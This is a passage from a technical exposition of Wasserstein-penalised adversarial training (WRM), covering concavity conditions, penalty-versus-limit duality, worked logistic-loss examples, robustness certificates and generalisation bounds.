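A network built from ReLUs has no finite L, because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and no fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs can bound that jump. So no value of γ guarantees strong concavity.

The simplest case is a loss that is itself a ReLU, max(0, z), of a single number z. If γ = 10 and the example is at x = −0.01, the slope there is zero, so gradient ascent stays at x, where the penalised loss is zero. Moving to z = 0.04 gives a loss of 0.04 and a penalty of 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, for a net gain of 0.015. Gradient ascent from x misses this higher peak for every x between −1/(4γ) and 0, an interval that shrinks as γ grows but never disappears.

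Sinha's team therefore recommend smooth units such as the sigmoid or the ELU (exponential linear unit). An ELU with scale 1 returns s for positive inputs s and eˢ − 1 for negative ones. Its slope on the negative side is eˢ, which rises to 1 at zero, matching the slope on the positive side. With any other scale, the two slopes differ at zero and the function has a kink there.

Smooth units make L finite, at least on a bounded range of inputs and weights, but L can still be large and hard to find. In a deep network, each layer can amplify the slopes and curvatures of the layers before it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that computing even the largest slope of a network is NP-hard, and that loose upper bounds for AlexNet are on the order of a million. Bounding L, which concerns curvature, is generally at least as difficult.

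A loose bound is costly because the distance moved depends on γ. From the stopping condition and the definition of L, it follows that

r ≤ ‖∇loss(x)‖ / (2γ − L)  when γ > L/2.

If the true L is 10 but the only available bound is 1,000, a cautious user who sets γ = 1,000 limits a picture with slope 1 to a move of about 0.0005. A γ just above 5 would give the same guarantee and allow far longer moves. Penalised training is therefore weak in the guaranteed regime partly because L is unknown and partly because some networks really do have large curvature.

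Users can instead measure the curvature at the data. The Hessian of the loss is the matrix of its second derivatives, and if its largest eigenvalue at a picture is below 2γ, the penalised search is strongly concave near that picture. On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues set γ to 0.04 times the average ℓ2 length of a training picture, or about 0.37. They report strong concavity for 98% of the training data, but when they halved γ, strong concavity failed for over 10%. These figures are for the trained model, so they don't show whether the search was strongly concave earlier in training. A Hessian at one point also cannot rule out a second peak further away.

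### Other ways to price a change

An adversary that could change the label as well as the image would easily raise the loss. Sinha et al. prevent this by placing an infinite penalty on any change of label. An infinite penalty on changes outside a small region of the image can likewise confine the perturbation to that region.

The price can also differ between directions. Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study costs of the form

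(z − x)ᵀ A(x) (z − x),

where A(x) is a positive definite matrix that may vary from one example to the next. The stopping condition becomes z* − x = A(x)⁻¹∇loss(z*)/(2γ). If A(x) has the entries 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the second number moves a quarter as far as the first for the same slope. In their application to investment portfolios, asset returns are cheaper to change when market prices imply larger future swings, so the adversary explores those changes more.

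The max norm is standard for hard limits but works less well as a penalty. The squared max norm depends only on the perturbation's largest entry, so subtracting it adds no curvature in directions that leave that entry unchanged, and a large γ no longer guarantees a single peak. Plain gradient ascent is also slow, because at each step the penalty shrinks only the entry or few entries that are currently largest.

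Sinha and colleagues offer a heuristic for this case. Each step of size η first follows the gradient of the loss alone, then clips every entry of the perturbation to a common level β, chosen so that the total amount clipped off equals 2γηβ. With entries of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and 2γη = 1, β is about 0.267, and the perturbation becomes (0.267, 0.267, 0.1). PGD also clips each entry, but always at ε, while β rises when the gradient is large and falls when γ is large.

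### The WRM algorithm

WRM repeats three lines:

1. Draw a training example (x, y).

2. Starting at z = x, search for a z whose value of loss(θ; z, y) − γ‖z − x‖² is within τ of the maximum.

3. Replace θ by θ − α∇θ loss(θ; z, y). If the parameters must lie in some set, project θ back onto it.

The first line is ordinary stochastic training. The second, the adversary's search, uses gradient ascent with the update

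z ← z + η × (∇loss(z) − 2γ(z − x)).

The last term pulls the picture back towards x, more strongly the further it has moved. PGD has no such pull inside the ball. The WRM update also keeps the size of the gradient, which PGD discards, so pictures with a small gradient move little.

Strong concavity makes this search fast. With η = 1/(2γ), the update simplifies to z ← x + ∇loss(z)/(2γ), which is the stopping condition used as an update rule. By the definition of L, each step multiplies the distance to z* by at most L/(2γ), which is below 1 exactly when γ > L/2. In the one-parameter example the factor is ½, so δ goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 as it approaches 1. At γ = L, fifteen steps reduce the remaining distance more than 30,000-fold. Sinha's team also used fifteen steps, but with step sizes that shrink as 1/√t, where t is the step number.

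The third line treats z as a constant, which Danskin's theorem permits. With z fixed, the penalty does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient and affects the model only by changing z. Strong concavity also rules out ties between worst perturbations, which the one-parameter model had at θ = 0 under a hard limit. With γ = 2, the worst perturbation is δ = θ, which changes smoothly, and the surrogate is 2θ², which has a gradient everywhere.

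### What the convergence theorem promises

The theorem of Sinha and colleagues concerns F(θ), the average surrogate over the training examples. Its assumptions use two constants besides L. The first, A, bounds how fast the gradient with respect to θ changes as θ changes. The second, B, bounds how fast that gradient changes as the picture moves, and also how fast the gradient with respect to the picture changes as θ changes. Let μ = 2γ − L be the curvature left over in the adversary's search (γ − L in the scaling of Sinha's team). Then the gradient of the surrogate changes at a rate of at most

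K = A + B²/μ,

and, with a suitable fixed step size, T steps of WRM satisfy

average over the steps of E‖∇F(θ)‖² ≤ σ√(8KΔ/T) + (2B²/μ)τ.

Here E is the average over the random draws of examples, σ² bounds the variance of the gradient from one example to another, and Δ is at least F's starting value minus its lowest possible value. The left side is small only if most steps are near stationary points, where F is almost flat. The first term on the right falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Ordinary stochastic training of a smooth non-convex loss has the same rate. The theorem doesn't guarantee a good stationary point, and ordinary training has no such guarantee either.

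Setting γ close to the threshold makes K large. In the one-parameter example, A, B and L are all 2. At γ = 2, K is 4, exactly the curvature of the surrogate 2θ². At γ = 1.1, the adversary is much stronger, μ is only 0.2, and K is 22, so the surrogate is more sharply curved and needs smaller training steps.

The last term in the bound comes from inexact search. If the search reaches a value within τ of the maximum, z is within a squared distance of 2τ/μ of z*, and the squared error in the gradient for θ is at most 2B²τ/μ. These errors do not accumulate over training, but they leave a floor that more training steps cannot remove. Sinha's team conclude that approximate search has limited effects. This holds when μ is well above zero, since a few more ascent steps then reduce τ quickly. Near the threshold, where μ is small, the search is slower and the same τ allows a larger gradient error.

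Another result does without strong concavity in the search, but requires a loss that is convex in θ. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues consider training with the full average gradient for H steps, where the adversary's perturbations fall short of the true surrogate by some average amount at each step. For the average of the models visited, F exceeds its minimum by at most

G_θ‖θ₀ − θ*‖/√H + the mean shortfall over the H steps,

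where G_θ bounds the gradient with respect to θ, θ₀ is the starting point and θ* the best model. If the search misses 0.05 of the surrogate on average, the final model can be worse than the best by up to 0.05 even after unlimited training. It does not matter whether the search stopped early or settled on the wrong peak. Neural networks are not convex in θ, but Abdollahpoorrostam's team expect the same conclusion to hold near local minima.

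The theorem of Sinha's team covers non-convex models, but it too makes an assumption that is hard to meet. It requires a single L that holds for every possible value of θ. Even the logistic linear classifier violates this, because its L grows with the square of the weights. The theorem is a reasonable guide only when the weights stay bounded during training and γ stays above the threshold for the largest weights reached.

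### Three points under a penalty and under a limit

Shafiee and colleagues prove that for linear models, the adversary's search over a whole picture reduces to a search over one number, the distance moved along the direction that changes the score fastest. Blanchet and colleagues use the same reduction to show that, under suitable conditions, each point moves further along a straight line as the adversary's budget grows.

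Let the weights w have length 1 and the labels be +1 or −1. The margin of an example is m = y(w · x), which is positive when the classifier is right. With weights of length 1 it is also the distance to the decision boundary, counted as negative on the wrong side. The logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and moving the example a distance r in the worst direction lowers its margin to m − r. With γ = 0.5 the stopping condition is

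r = 1 / (1 + e^(m − r)).

L is ¼ here, so the threshold is γ = 0.125 and the solution is unique. The right-hand side is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label after the move. This probability also multiplies the example in the gradient with respect to w, so it measures how strongly the example influences the model. For this choice of γ, the distance an example moves equals its weight in the gradient.

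With the penalty, an example that is safely right with margin 2 moves by 0.134, one on the boundary with margin 0 moves by 0.659, and one already wrong with margin −1 moves by 0.866. The mean squared distance is about 0.401, so a hard ball with the same mean has radius ε ≈ 0.633 and moves all three by that amount.

| Margin | Distance moved, penalty | Weight, penalty | Distance moved, hard ball | Weight, hard ball | Weight, clean training |
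|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.633 | 0.203 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.653 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.837 | 0.731 |

The penalised adversary puts 62% of its total squared distance into the example that is already wrong and less than 2% into the safe one, while the hard-limited adversary puts a third into each example. For the same mean squared distance, this unequal split raises the average loss from 0.711 to 1.077, compared with 1.032 for the hard-limited adversary.

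Compared with the hard ball, the penalty puts more emphasis on points that are already wrong. The wrong example supplies 49% of the total weight in the gradient under the ball and 52% under the penalty, while the safe example's share drops from 12% to 8%. Clean training gives the wrong example 54%, so the penalty keeps the balance between examples close to that of ordinary training, while the ball makes it more even. Attacking a wrong example harder has no direct effect on accuracy, because the example is already wrong. A user who mainly wants to protect correct answers may prefer the ball, which trains the safe example against a perturbation almost five times as long as the penalty's.

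This pattern comes from the shape of the logistic loss, whose steepness rises towards 1 as the margin becomes more negative. The probability of the wrong label, 1/(1 + eᵐ), is instead steepest at the boundary and flattens on both sides. With that as the loss and the same γ, the three examples would move by about 0.11, 0.25 and 0.18, so the boundary example would move the furthest.

When a neural network's answer is badly wrong, cross-entropy still has a large slope with respect to the network's output. But the adversary changes the picture, so the size of the change depends on this slope multiplied by how quickly the output changes with the picture. The adversary may therefore change a badly misclassified picture less than a correctly classified one if the output is nearly flat around the first and changes quickly around the second.

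## When the limit and the penalty are equivalent, and when they are not

In the last example, the penalty and the hard limit moved the three points by different distances, although the mean squared distance was the same. With a single example, there is no movement to divide among points, and for some losses every radius ε has a matching penalty weight γ that leads the adversary to the same perturbation. For the logistic loss, however, a wide range of radii can have no matching weight.

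### A bound that always holds

Let z be any picture within a distance ε of x. Adding and subtracting the penalty gives

loss(z) = [loss(z) − γ‖z − x‖²] + γ‖z − x‖² ≤ φ_γ(x) + γε².

The bracket cannot exceed the surrogate φ_γ(x), which is its maximum over all pictures, and the squared distance cannot exceed ε². Since this holds for every z in the ball, it holds for the worst one:

worst loss within ε ≤ γε² + φ_γ(x)  for every γ ≥ 0.

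This inequality, called weak duality, holds whatever the shape of the loss. It gives an upper bound on the worst loss, whereas PGD gives a lower bound. The upper bound requires the true maximum φ_γ(x). If gradient ascent stops at a lower peak, the computed value may be too small to be an upper bound.

The two sides are equal when some z in the ball attains the maximum φ_γ(x) and either γ is zero or z lies at a distance of exactly ε from x. Solving the penalized problem for any γ therefore also solves at least one hard-limited problem exactly. If the adversary attains the penalized maximum at a distance r from x, the picture it has found is also the worst one in the ball of radius r.

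The converse, that every radius has a matching γ, depends on one curve. Let v(u) be the worst loss within a squared distance u of x. The surrogate is the maximum of v(u) − γu over all u, so a given γ is exact at radius ε if and only if

v(u) ≤ v(ε²) + γ(u − ε²)  for every u ≥ 0.

On a graph of v, this is a straight line of slope γ that touches the curve at ε² and never falls below it. A concave curve has such a line at every positive radius. Where the curve lies below a line segment joining two of its points, any straight line that touches it must fall below it elsewhere. The best penalised bound there is the height of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above v.

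The horizontal axis is squared distance, which makes concavity easier to satisfy. A loss that rises at a constant slope G has v(u) = loss(x) + G√u, which is concave, and the matching weight is γ = G/(2ε). v can also be concave when the loss curves upwards, if it doesn't curve too sharply. For smooth losses, when γ exceeds L/2, the penalised search has a single peak, which moves continuously outwards as γ falls. Every radius the peak passes has a matching γ, so the equivalence can fail only at larger radii.

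### A radius that no penalty selects

Suppose a linear classifier has weights of length 1 and classifies an example correctly with margin 5. If the adversary moves the example a distance r in the worst direction, the logistic loss becomes log(1 + e^(r−5)). Let the penalty weight γ be 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.125 for the penalized loss to have a single peak.

| Distance r | Loss | Penalty 0.05r² | Loss minus penalty |
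|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0067 | 0 | 0.0067 |
| 0.072 | 0.0072 | 0.0003 | 0.0070 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 1.250 | −0.557 |
| 9.93 | 4.935 | 4.928 | 0.0070 |

At this γ, the distances r and 10 − r always give the same difference between loss and penalty, so 0.072 and 9.93 tie exactly for the maximum. With a slightly larger γ, the adversary stays within 0.072 of the example, and with a slightly smaller one, it moves beyond 9.93. No γ makes it choose a distance in between.

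An adversary with a hard limit of ε = 5 moves the example exactly to the decision boundary, where the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The best penalised bound, at γ = 0.05, is 0.05 × 25 + 0.007 = 1.257. Other weights give looser bounds, such as about 2.25 at γ = 0.04 and about 1.51 at γ = 0.06. The difference between the best bound and the true worst loss, here 0.564, is the duality gap.

The stopping condition from the previous section holds at r = 5, where the slope of the loss is 0.5 and 0.5/(2 × 0.05) = 5. But this point is a local minimum of the penalized objective, between two peaks, so gradient ascent from either side moves away from it. A user who computes γ from the slope at the edge of the ball would get an adversary that moves away from that edge.

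The gap arises because the loss of a safe example barely changes over the first few units of movement but increases quickly beyond the boundary. A penalised adversary therefore either hardly moves the example or moves it far past the boundary. For this classifier, v is concave whenever the margin is 2 or less, and every radius then has a matching γ. For a larger margin m, two distances are equally good for the adversary at γ = 1/(4m), and no γ produces the distances between them. The three examples compared earlier had margins of 2, 0 and −1, so none of them had a gap.

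### Moving part of the mass

The gap closes if the adversary may divide the example. Think of the example as one unit of probability mass. The adversary sends about 25.4% of it to a distance of 9.93 and the remaining 74.6% to a distance of 0.072. The mean squared distance is

0.254 × 98.6 + 0.746 × 0.005 ≈ 25,

the same as for a move of 5 by the whole example. The expected loss is 0.254 × 4.935 + 0.746 × 0.007, or about 1.257, which equals the best penalised bound. Weak duality applies to averages as well, so no other division of the mass with the same mean squared distance can do more harm.

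A single image cannot be split between two distances, but this matters little in a large dataset. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 examples with margin 5. The adversary can move 253 of them by 9.93 and the other 747 by 0.072. The mean squared distance is then 24.94 and the average loss is 1.254, nearly the full 1.257, without splitting any example. In general, the adversary can switch the tied examples to their longer distances one at a time until it reaches the limit on the mean squared distance. At most one example then needs splitting. The gap closes mainly because the limit now applies to the average, so the adversary can move most examples very little and a few much further.

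### The duality theorem

To state the result for any dataset, let P be the distribution that gives each of the n training examples a mass of 1/n, and let Q be the distribution after the adversary has moved the mass. A coupling, or transport plan, specifies how much mass moves from each point x to each point z. Let c(z, x) be the cost of moving a unit of mass from x to z. The transport cost W_c(Q, P) is then the lowest average cost of any plan that turns P into Q. When c(z, x) = ‖z − x‖², W_c is the square of the Wasserstein distance of order 2. The distributions with W_c(Q, P) ≤ ρ form a Wasserstein ball around the training data.

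For every ρ > 0, the duality theorem states that

max over Q with W_c(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[loss]  =  min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[φ_γ] }.

E_Q and E_P are averages under the distributions Q and P. If no Q attains the maximum, the left side is the least upper bound. The equality is called strong duality. It replaces a search over all distributions with a search over the single number γ, plus a separate penalised search at each training example.

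Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved the theorem under mild conditions. The loss needs a finite average over P and must be upper semicontinuous, which means that it may jump, but at the jump it must take the higher value. The cost must be lower semicontinuous, the mirror image of that condition, and zero only when nothing moves. Neither the loss nor the cost has to be convex or concave. Sinha and colleagues use the theorem for continuous losses and costs, together with a companion result for a fixed γ:

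max over Q of { E_Q[loss] − γW_c(Q, P) }  =  E_P[φ_γ].

When the penalty weight is fixed and there is no limit on the total distance, how far the adversary moves one example does not affect how far it can move another. The search over distributions therefore splits into a separate search for each example, which is why WRM can handle images one at a time.

*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives a short proof that shows why the gap disappears. Suppose the distributions Q₀ and Q₁ have transport costs of at most ρ₀ and ρ₁. A half-and-half mixture of the two has a transport cost of at most (ρ₀ + ρ₁)/2, and its expected loss is halfway between theirs. Other proportions give the corresponding weighted averages. The worst expected loss is therefore a concave function of the budget, even if the worst loss at a single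 example is not. At every positive budget, a line touches this concave curve without passing below it anywhere, and the slope of that line is the matching γ.

The argument can fail at a budget of exactly zero. Zhang's team give the example of a loss that is 0 at the data point and 1 everywhere else. The adversary can raise the loss to 1 with any positive budget, but the loss stays at 0 with no budget. The penalised bound is 1 in both cases, because the penalty for a tiny move is almost zero however large the penalty weight is. This problem does not arise if the loss is continuous and the transport cost can control its growth.

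### How the adversary spends an average budget

Blanchet and Murthy also describe the worst transport plan, if one exists. It moves mass only to points that attain the maximum in φ_γ at the best γ, and it uses the whole budget unless γ is zero. If γ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to where the loss is highest, so a larger budget would not increase the loss.

When several destinations tie, the plan may have to mix them to use exactly ρ. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), Gao and Kleywegt mix the nearest and farthest of the tied destinations and choose the proportions to meet the budget, as with the 25.4% and 74.6% above.

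This division is easy to see with classification error, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The adversary gains only by moving a picture over the decision boundary and has no reason to move it further. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that for a finite dataset the adversary's problem is a fractional knapsack problem. Every flipped picture adds the same loss, so the adversary first flips the pictures that need the smallest changes, then uses the remaining distance to flip a fraction of the next picture's probability mass.

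Suppose a classifier gets four pictures right, and they lie at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 from the boundary. The squared distances are 0.25, 1, 4 and 9. A hard limit of 1 lets the adversary flip the two nearest pictures, for an error of 50%. A limit of ρ = 1 on the average squared distance allows a total of 4 across the four pictures. Flipping the two nearest uses 1.25, and the remaining 2.75 is enough to flip 69% of the third picture's weight. The worst error is therefore 2.69/4, or 67.2%.

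The penalised side of the theorem gives the same number. If a correctly classified picture is at distance d from the boundary, flipping it gains the adversary 1 and incurs a penalty of γd², so its surrogate is the larger of 0 and 1 − γd². At γ = 0.25 the four surrogates are 0.9375, 0.75, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.422, and adding γρ = 0.25 gives 0.672. For the third picture, the penalty exactly equals the gain, which is why the adversary can flip any fraction of it.

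The two kinds of limit also differ when they are very small. A hard limit below 0.5 leaves all four pictures correctly classified, but an average budget of 0.01 raises the error to 4%, because the adversary can move 16% of the nearest picture's mass across the boundary. For small enough budgets, the added error is the budget divided by the smallest cost of flipping any correctly classified example. Ho-Nguyen and Wright conclude that training against a sufficiently small average budget selects, among the classifiers with the fewest errors on clean data, the one whose nearest correctly classified example is farthest from the boundary. At larger budgets, training maximises the average distance to the boundary over some fraction of the examples closest to it.

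### Average budgets and limits on every example

The penalty is thus dual to a limit on the average squared distance, while the hard-constrained version limits every example separately. With a radius of √ρ for each example, Sinha and colleagues put the quantities in order:

average of the worst losses within √ρ  ≤  worst loss under the average budget ρ  ≤  γρ + E_P[φ_γ].

An adversary that moves every example by at most √ρ also respects the average budget, so the left inequality holds. The right inequality becomes an equality at the best γ, but the left one can remain strict. For the example with margin 5 and ρ = 25, the three quantities are 0.693, 1.257 and 1.257. The penalised bound is therefore valid for the hard limit but can be too high, even with the best γ.

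Both limits use Wasserstein distances, which form a family indexed by an order p. The distance of order p is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distances moved under the best transport plan. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that it never falls as p increases, and that it converges to the Wasserstein distance of order infinity as p goes to infinity. The order-infinity distance depends only on the longest distance moved, regardless of how much mass moves that far.

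The divided example shows how higher orders give more weight to large moves. With a quarter of its mass at 9.93 and the rest near the start, its Wasserstein distance from the original is about 2.57 at order 1, 5 at order 2, 7.05 at order 4, 8.66 at order 10 and 9.93 at order infinity. The divided distribution therefore fits in a ball of radius 5 at order 2 but not at any higher order.

A Wasserstein ball of order infinity and radius ε around the data distribution contains exactly the distributions that the adversary can reach without moving any mass further than ε. The adversary maximizes the average loss by moving each example to the point within ε of it where the loss is highest. This maximum is the average of the examples' worst-case losses, which is the objective of hard-constrained training.

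The choice of order can matter more than the choice of radius. The worst expected losses for the example with margin 5 and radius 5 are as follows.

| Order | What the ball limits | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean distance | 5.007 |
| 2 | root mean squared distance | 1.257 |
| infinity | largest distance | 0.693 |

At order 1, the adversary moves a tiny amount of probability mass extremely far. The logistic loss eventually rises by 1 for each unit of distance, so a mean distance of 5 adds nearly 5 to the clean loss of 0.007. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a general upper bound for order 1: the ordinary loss plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss. This bound is exact for logistic regression. With real images, the pixel range would prevent such long moves and lower the loss.

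At order infinity, splitting the mass no longer helps the adversary, because the budget limits the largest distance that any of the mass moves. If half the mass moves by 9.93 and half stays put, the largest distance is still 9.93. The mixing argument, which shows that the worst loss is concave in an average budget, therefore doesn't apply to the radius of a hard ball. The example with margin 5 keeps its gap even if the hard-limited adversary may split the mass.

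### The hard ball as an extreme price

The duality theorem also covers the hard-constrained version if the transport cost is zero for moves of up to ε and infinite for longer ones. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) uses this cost with a version of the theorem that allows infinite costs. For any γ > 0, the penalised adversary can then move anywhere in the ball without penalty but can never leave it, so the surrogate is the worst loss in the ball and doesn't depend on γ. The minimum over γ in the theorem is no longer needed either, because the term γρ goes to zero as γ does, whatever the budget ρ.

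The squared distance and this all-or-nothing cost are the two ends of a range. Birrell and Shen study costs in between, which are free up to a radius ε and then rise with the excess distance. If the cost is the squared excess, the adversary pays γ(r − ε)² for a move of length r > ε. It will leave the ball only for an especially harmful picture nearby. When the slope of the loss never exceeds G, a bound by Birrell and Shen implies that

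worst loss within ε  ≤  surrogate  ≤  worst loss within ε + G²/(4γ).

For G = 1 and γ = 10, the surrogate is at most 0.025 above the hard-limited value. As γ grows, this version approaches the hard limit of radius ε. The plain squared penalty is the case ε = 0, so raising its γ brings it closer to ordinary training.

### Fixed distance or fixed price

The envelope theorem makes the relation between limit and penalty precise. It extends Danskin's theorem from the model's parameters to the limit and the penalty weight. If the worst perturbation is unique, only the direct effect of γ on the penalty counts:

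dφ_γ/dγ = −r²,

where r is the distance moved. In the other direction, suppose the worst point lies on the edge of an ℓ2 ball. Widening the radius by a tiny amount raises the worst loss by the slope of the loss times that amount, and it raises the squared radius by 2ε times that amount. The ratio is the gain per unit of squared distance:

dv/d(ε²) = slope/(2ε).

This ratio is the limit's implicit penalty coefficient. Under a penalty, the adversary stops where the slope equals 2γr, so in both versions the slope at the stopping point is twice the coefficient times the distance. With a hard limit, the distance is ε for every example and the coefficient varies, while with a penalty, the coefficient is always γ and the distance varies. The three examples from the previous section show both patterns, with γ = 0.5 and a hard limit that gives the same mean squared distance.

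| Margin | Distance, hard ball | Price, hard ball | Distance, penalty | Price, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.633 | 0.16 | 0.134 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.633 | 0.52 | 0.659 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.633 | 0.66 | 0.866 | 0.50 |

Under the hard limit, an extra unit of squared distance raises the loss about four times as much at the wrong example as at the safe one. An adversary limited only in its average squared distance would therefore move the safe example less and the other two more. Each small transfer of squared distance raises the total loss until the gain per extra unit is the same at all three examples, here 0.5. This is why the penalised adversary raised the average loss further than the hard-limited one. By the duality theorem, no other allocation with the same average squared distance raises the average loss more.

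At a tie, the surrogate has a kink as a function of γ. For the example with margin 5, the envelope formula gives a slope of about −98.6 just below γ = 0.05 and −0.005 just above it. The slope is minus the squared distance, so no value of γ produces a squared distance between 0.005 and about 98.6.

All these results concern the adversary's search against a fixed model. Training adds a minimisation over θ, which by duality becomes a joint one:

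minimise over θ and γ ≥ 0:  γρ + F_γ(θ),

where F_γ(θ) is the average surrogate. WRM keeps γ fixed and adjusts only θ. Suppose it reaches a minimum of F_γ, where the adversary's mean squared distance is ρ̂, and each worst perturbation is unique. With ρ = ρ̂, the joint objective is then flat in both θ and γ. If the loss is convex in θ, as for a linear classifier with logistic loss, the joint objective is convex too, and the model is also the best possible one against the average budget ρ̂. A neural network has no such guarantee, and another network paired with a different γ might do better against the same budget.

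Reproducing hard-constrained training with squared-distance penalties would be even more difficult, because each picture would need its own γ, and the right values would change whenever θ changed. For pictures like the example with margin 5, no γ would work.

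## What can be proved about a model trained with the penalty

By the duality theorem, any fixed model, penalty weight γ ≥ 0 and average budget ρ satisfy

worst average loss under budget ρ  ≤  γρ + mean surrogate.

Sinha and colleagues call the right-hand side a certificate of robustness. An adversary who moves the examples by a mean squared distance of at most ρ cannot push the average loss above that bound, whatever search method the adversary uses.

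The inequality holds for every model, including one trained with PGD. But WRM minimises the mean surrogate, so a model trained with WRM at a given γ should have close to the lowest possible certificate at that γ.

### The budget at which the bound is exact

Let zᵢ* be the point to which the penalised adversary moves example xᵢ. The achieved robustness is the mean squared distance of these moves:

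ρ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ* − xᵢ‖².

A user of WRM chooses γ, and the search then determines ρ̂. The certificate is exact at ρ = ρ̂. The surrogate at xᵢ is the loss at zᵢ* minus γ times the squared distance moved, so the mean surrogate is the average loss at the moved examples minus γρ̂. The certificate adds γρ̂ back, so it equals the average loss at the moved examples. An adversary with budget ρ̂ can cause this loss, and the inequality shows that it cannot cause more.

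For the three points with margins 2, 0 and −1 at γ = 0.5, ρ̂ is about 0.401 and the mean surrogate is 0.876. The certificate is 0.5 × 0.401 + 0.876, or 1.077, which is the average loss the penalised adversary caused.

For a fixed γ, the certificate is a straight line in ρ. It equals the true worst loss at ρ̂ and is at least as large at every other ρ.

| Average budget ρ | Certificate at γ = 0.5 | Worst loss, average budget ρ | Worst loss, hard limit √ρ |
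|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.876 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| 0.401 | 1.077 | 1.077 | 1.032 |
| 1 | 1.376 | 1.319 | 1.251 |

A user who cares about ρ = 1 can, without retraining the model, repeat the search with γ ≈ 0.34 and get the exact value of 1.319.

### From the certificate to a hard limit

If an adversary moves no example further than ε, the average squared distance is at most ε², so the certificate at ρ = ε² is also an upper bound on the worst-case loss under the hard limit. In the example, with ε ≈ 0.633, that loss is 1.032, and the certificate is 0.045 higher.

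The distance here is ℓ2, so covering an ℓ∞ ball requires a much larger budget. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 requires ρ = 3.02, twelve times the 0.25 required for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A certificate at ρ = 3.02 is also looser, because it covers many perturbations that exceed the ℓ∞ limit.

### From the loss to the error rate

A classifier gets an example wrong when some other label has at least as much probability as the correct one. The correct label then has a probability of at most ½, and the cross-entropy is at least log 2, about 0.693. If a fraction e of the examples is wrong, the average loss is at least e × log 2, so

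worst error rate  ≤  certificate / log 2.

For the three points, this gives a bound of 1.077/0.693, or 155%, which rules out nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. If the example on the boundary counts as wrong, the true worst error rate is 67% under the hard limit and 77% under the average budget. The average budget gives a higher rate because the adversary can use all of it to get 30% of the safe example's mass misclassified.

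The conversion gives a loose bound because the loss has no upper limit. One example with a loss of 6.93 adds as much to the bound as ten examples that are only just misclassified. Even without an adversary, the clean loss of 0.711 gives a bound of 103% on the error rate. The certificate would have to be below 0.069 to guarantee an error rate below 10%.

Bounding each example separately can give a tighter result. The worst loss on a labelled example within ε is at most γε² plus its surrogate. If this bound is below log 2, no perturbation within ε can make the answer wrong. The safe example has a surrogate of 0.135, which gives a bound of 0.335 at ε ≈ 0.633, so its answer is secure. The other two examples fail this check, so at most two of the three can be wrong, which matches the true worst error rate under the hard limit.

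The average certificate does not provide this assurance for a particular input. In the example, an average of 1.077 comes from losses that range from 0.14 to 2.01 after the moves. The check on a single example also needs a label, which a new picture lacks. One can use the model's own answer as the label, but the check then shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

### If the search misses the maximum

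The certificate is valid only if the search finds the true surrogate. In the earlier example with the loss max(0, z) and γ = 10, gradient ascent computes a surrogate of zero instead of 0.015. For a distance of 0.05, this gives a certificate of 10 × 0.0025 + 0 = 0.025, but a move of that length produces a loss of 0.04.

When γ > L/2, the penalised objective is strongly concave, which limits the error from stopping the search early. If the objective's gradient has length g where the search stops, the true surrogate exceeds the computed value by at most g²/(2(2γ − L)). Adding this amount to the computed value restores a valid bound, provided that L or an upper bound on it is known. When γ is below L/2, no such correction is available, and the certificate becomes an estimate.

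Strong concavity held for 98% of the MNIST training digits. If the loss on the other 2% could reach 10, the computed mean surrogate could be too low by as much as 0.2, which is a large error for a network that classifies at least 99% of clean test digits correctly.

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, derives an upper bound on the loss under the average budget without requiring the loss to be smooth or its slope to be limited. For each distance t, Chu finds the largest rise in loss that a perturbation of size at most t can cause on any training example. Chu then plots this rise against t² and draws the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the plot. The bound is the clean loss plus the curve's height at ρ.

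Among the three points, the example that the model already gets wrong has the largest rise in loss at every distance. At ρ = 0.401 its loss rises by 0.498, which gives a Chu bound of 1.209. This is looser than the 1.077 from duality because Chu's bound treats every example as if it were as vulnerable as the worst one.

The exact rises are intractable to compute for most networks, so Chu replaces them with larger concave functions built layer by layer. For a sigmoid unit, whose steepest slope is ¼, an input change of 4 can change the output by at most 0.76, whereas a bound based on the slope alone would allow 1. The resulting bound can be computed without searching for perturbations and covers Wasserstein budgets of every order, including the hard limit. It may still be loose for deep networks, because the layers' worst cases need not occur together.

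### Bounds for new data

Everything so far concerns a fixed set of examples. To extend the certificate to the distribution from which the examples came, Sinha and colleagues assume that the loss never exceeds some number M in absolute value. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ over the draw of n training examples,

worst average loss on new data under budget ρ  ≤  γρ + mean surrogate on the training set + statistical error.

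This holds for all models, budgets and penalty weights at once, so a user may train the model and choose γ after seeing the data.

One part of the statistical error is proportional to M√(t/n) and accounts for an unlucky draw of training data. The other part also shrinks as 1/√n but grows with the richness of the model class, which Sinha's team measures with covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of loss functions needed so that every loss function the class can produce is within a given distance of one of them at every possible input.

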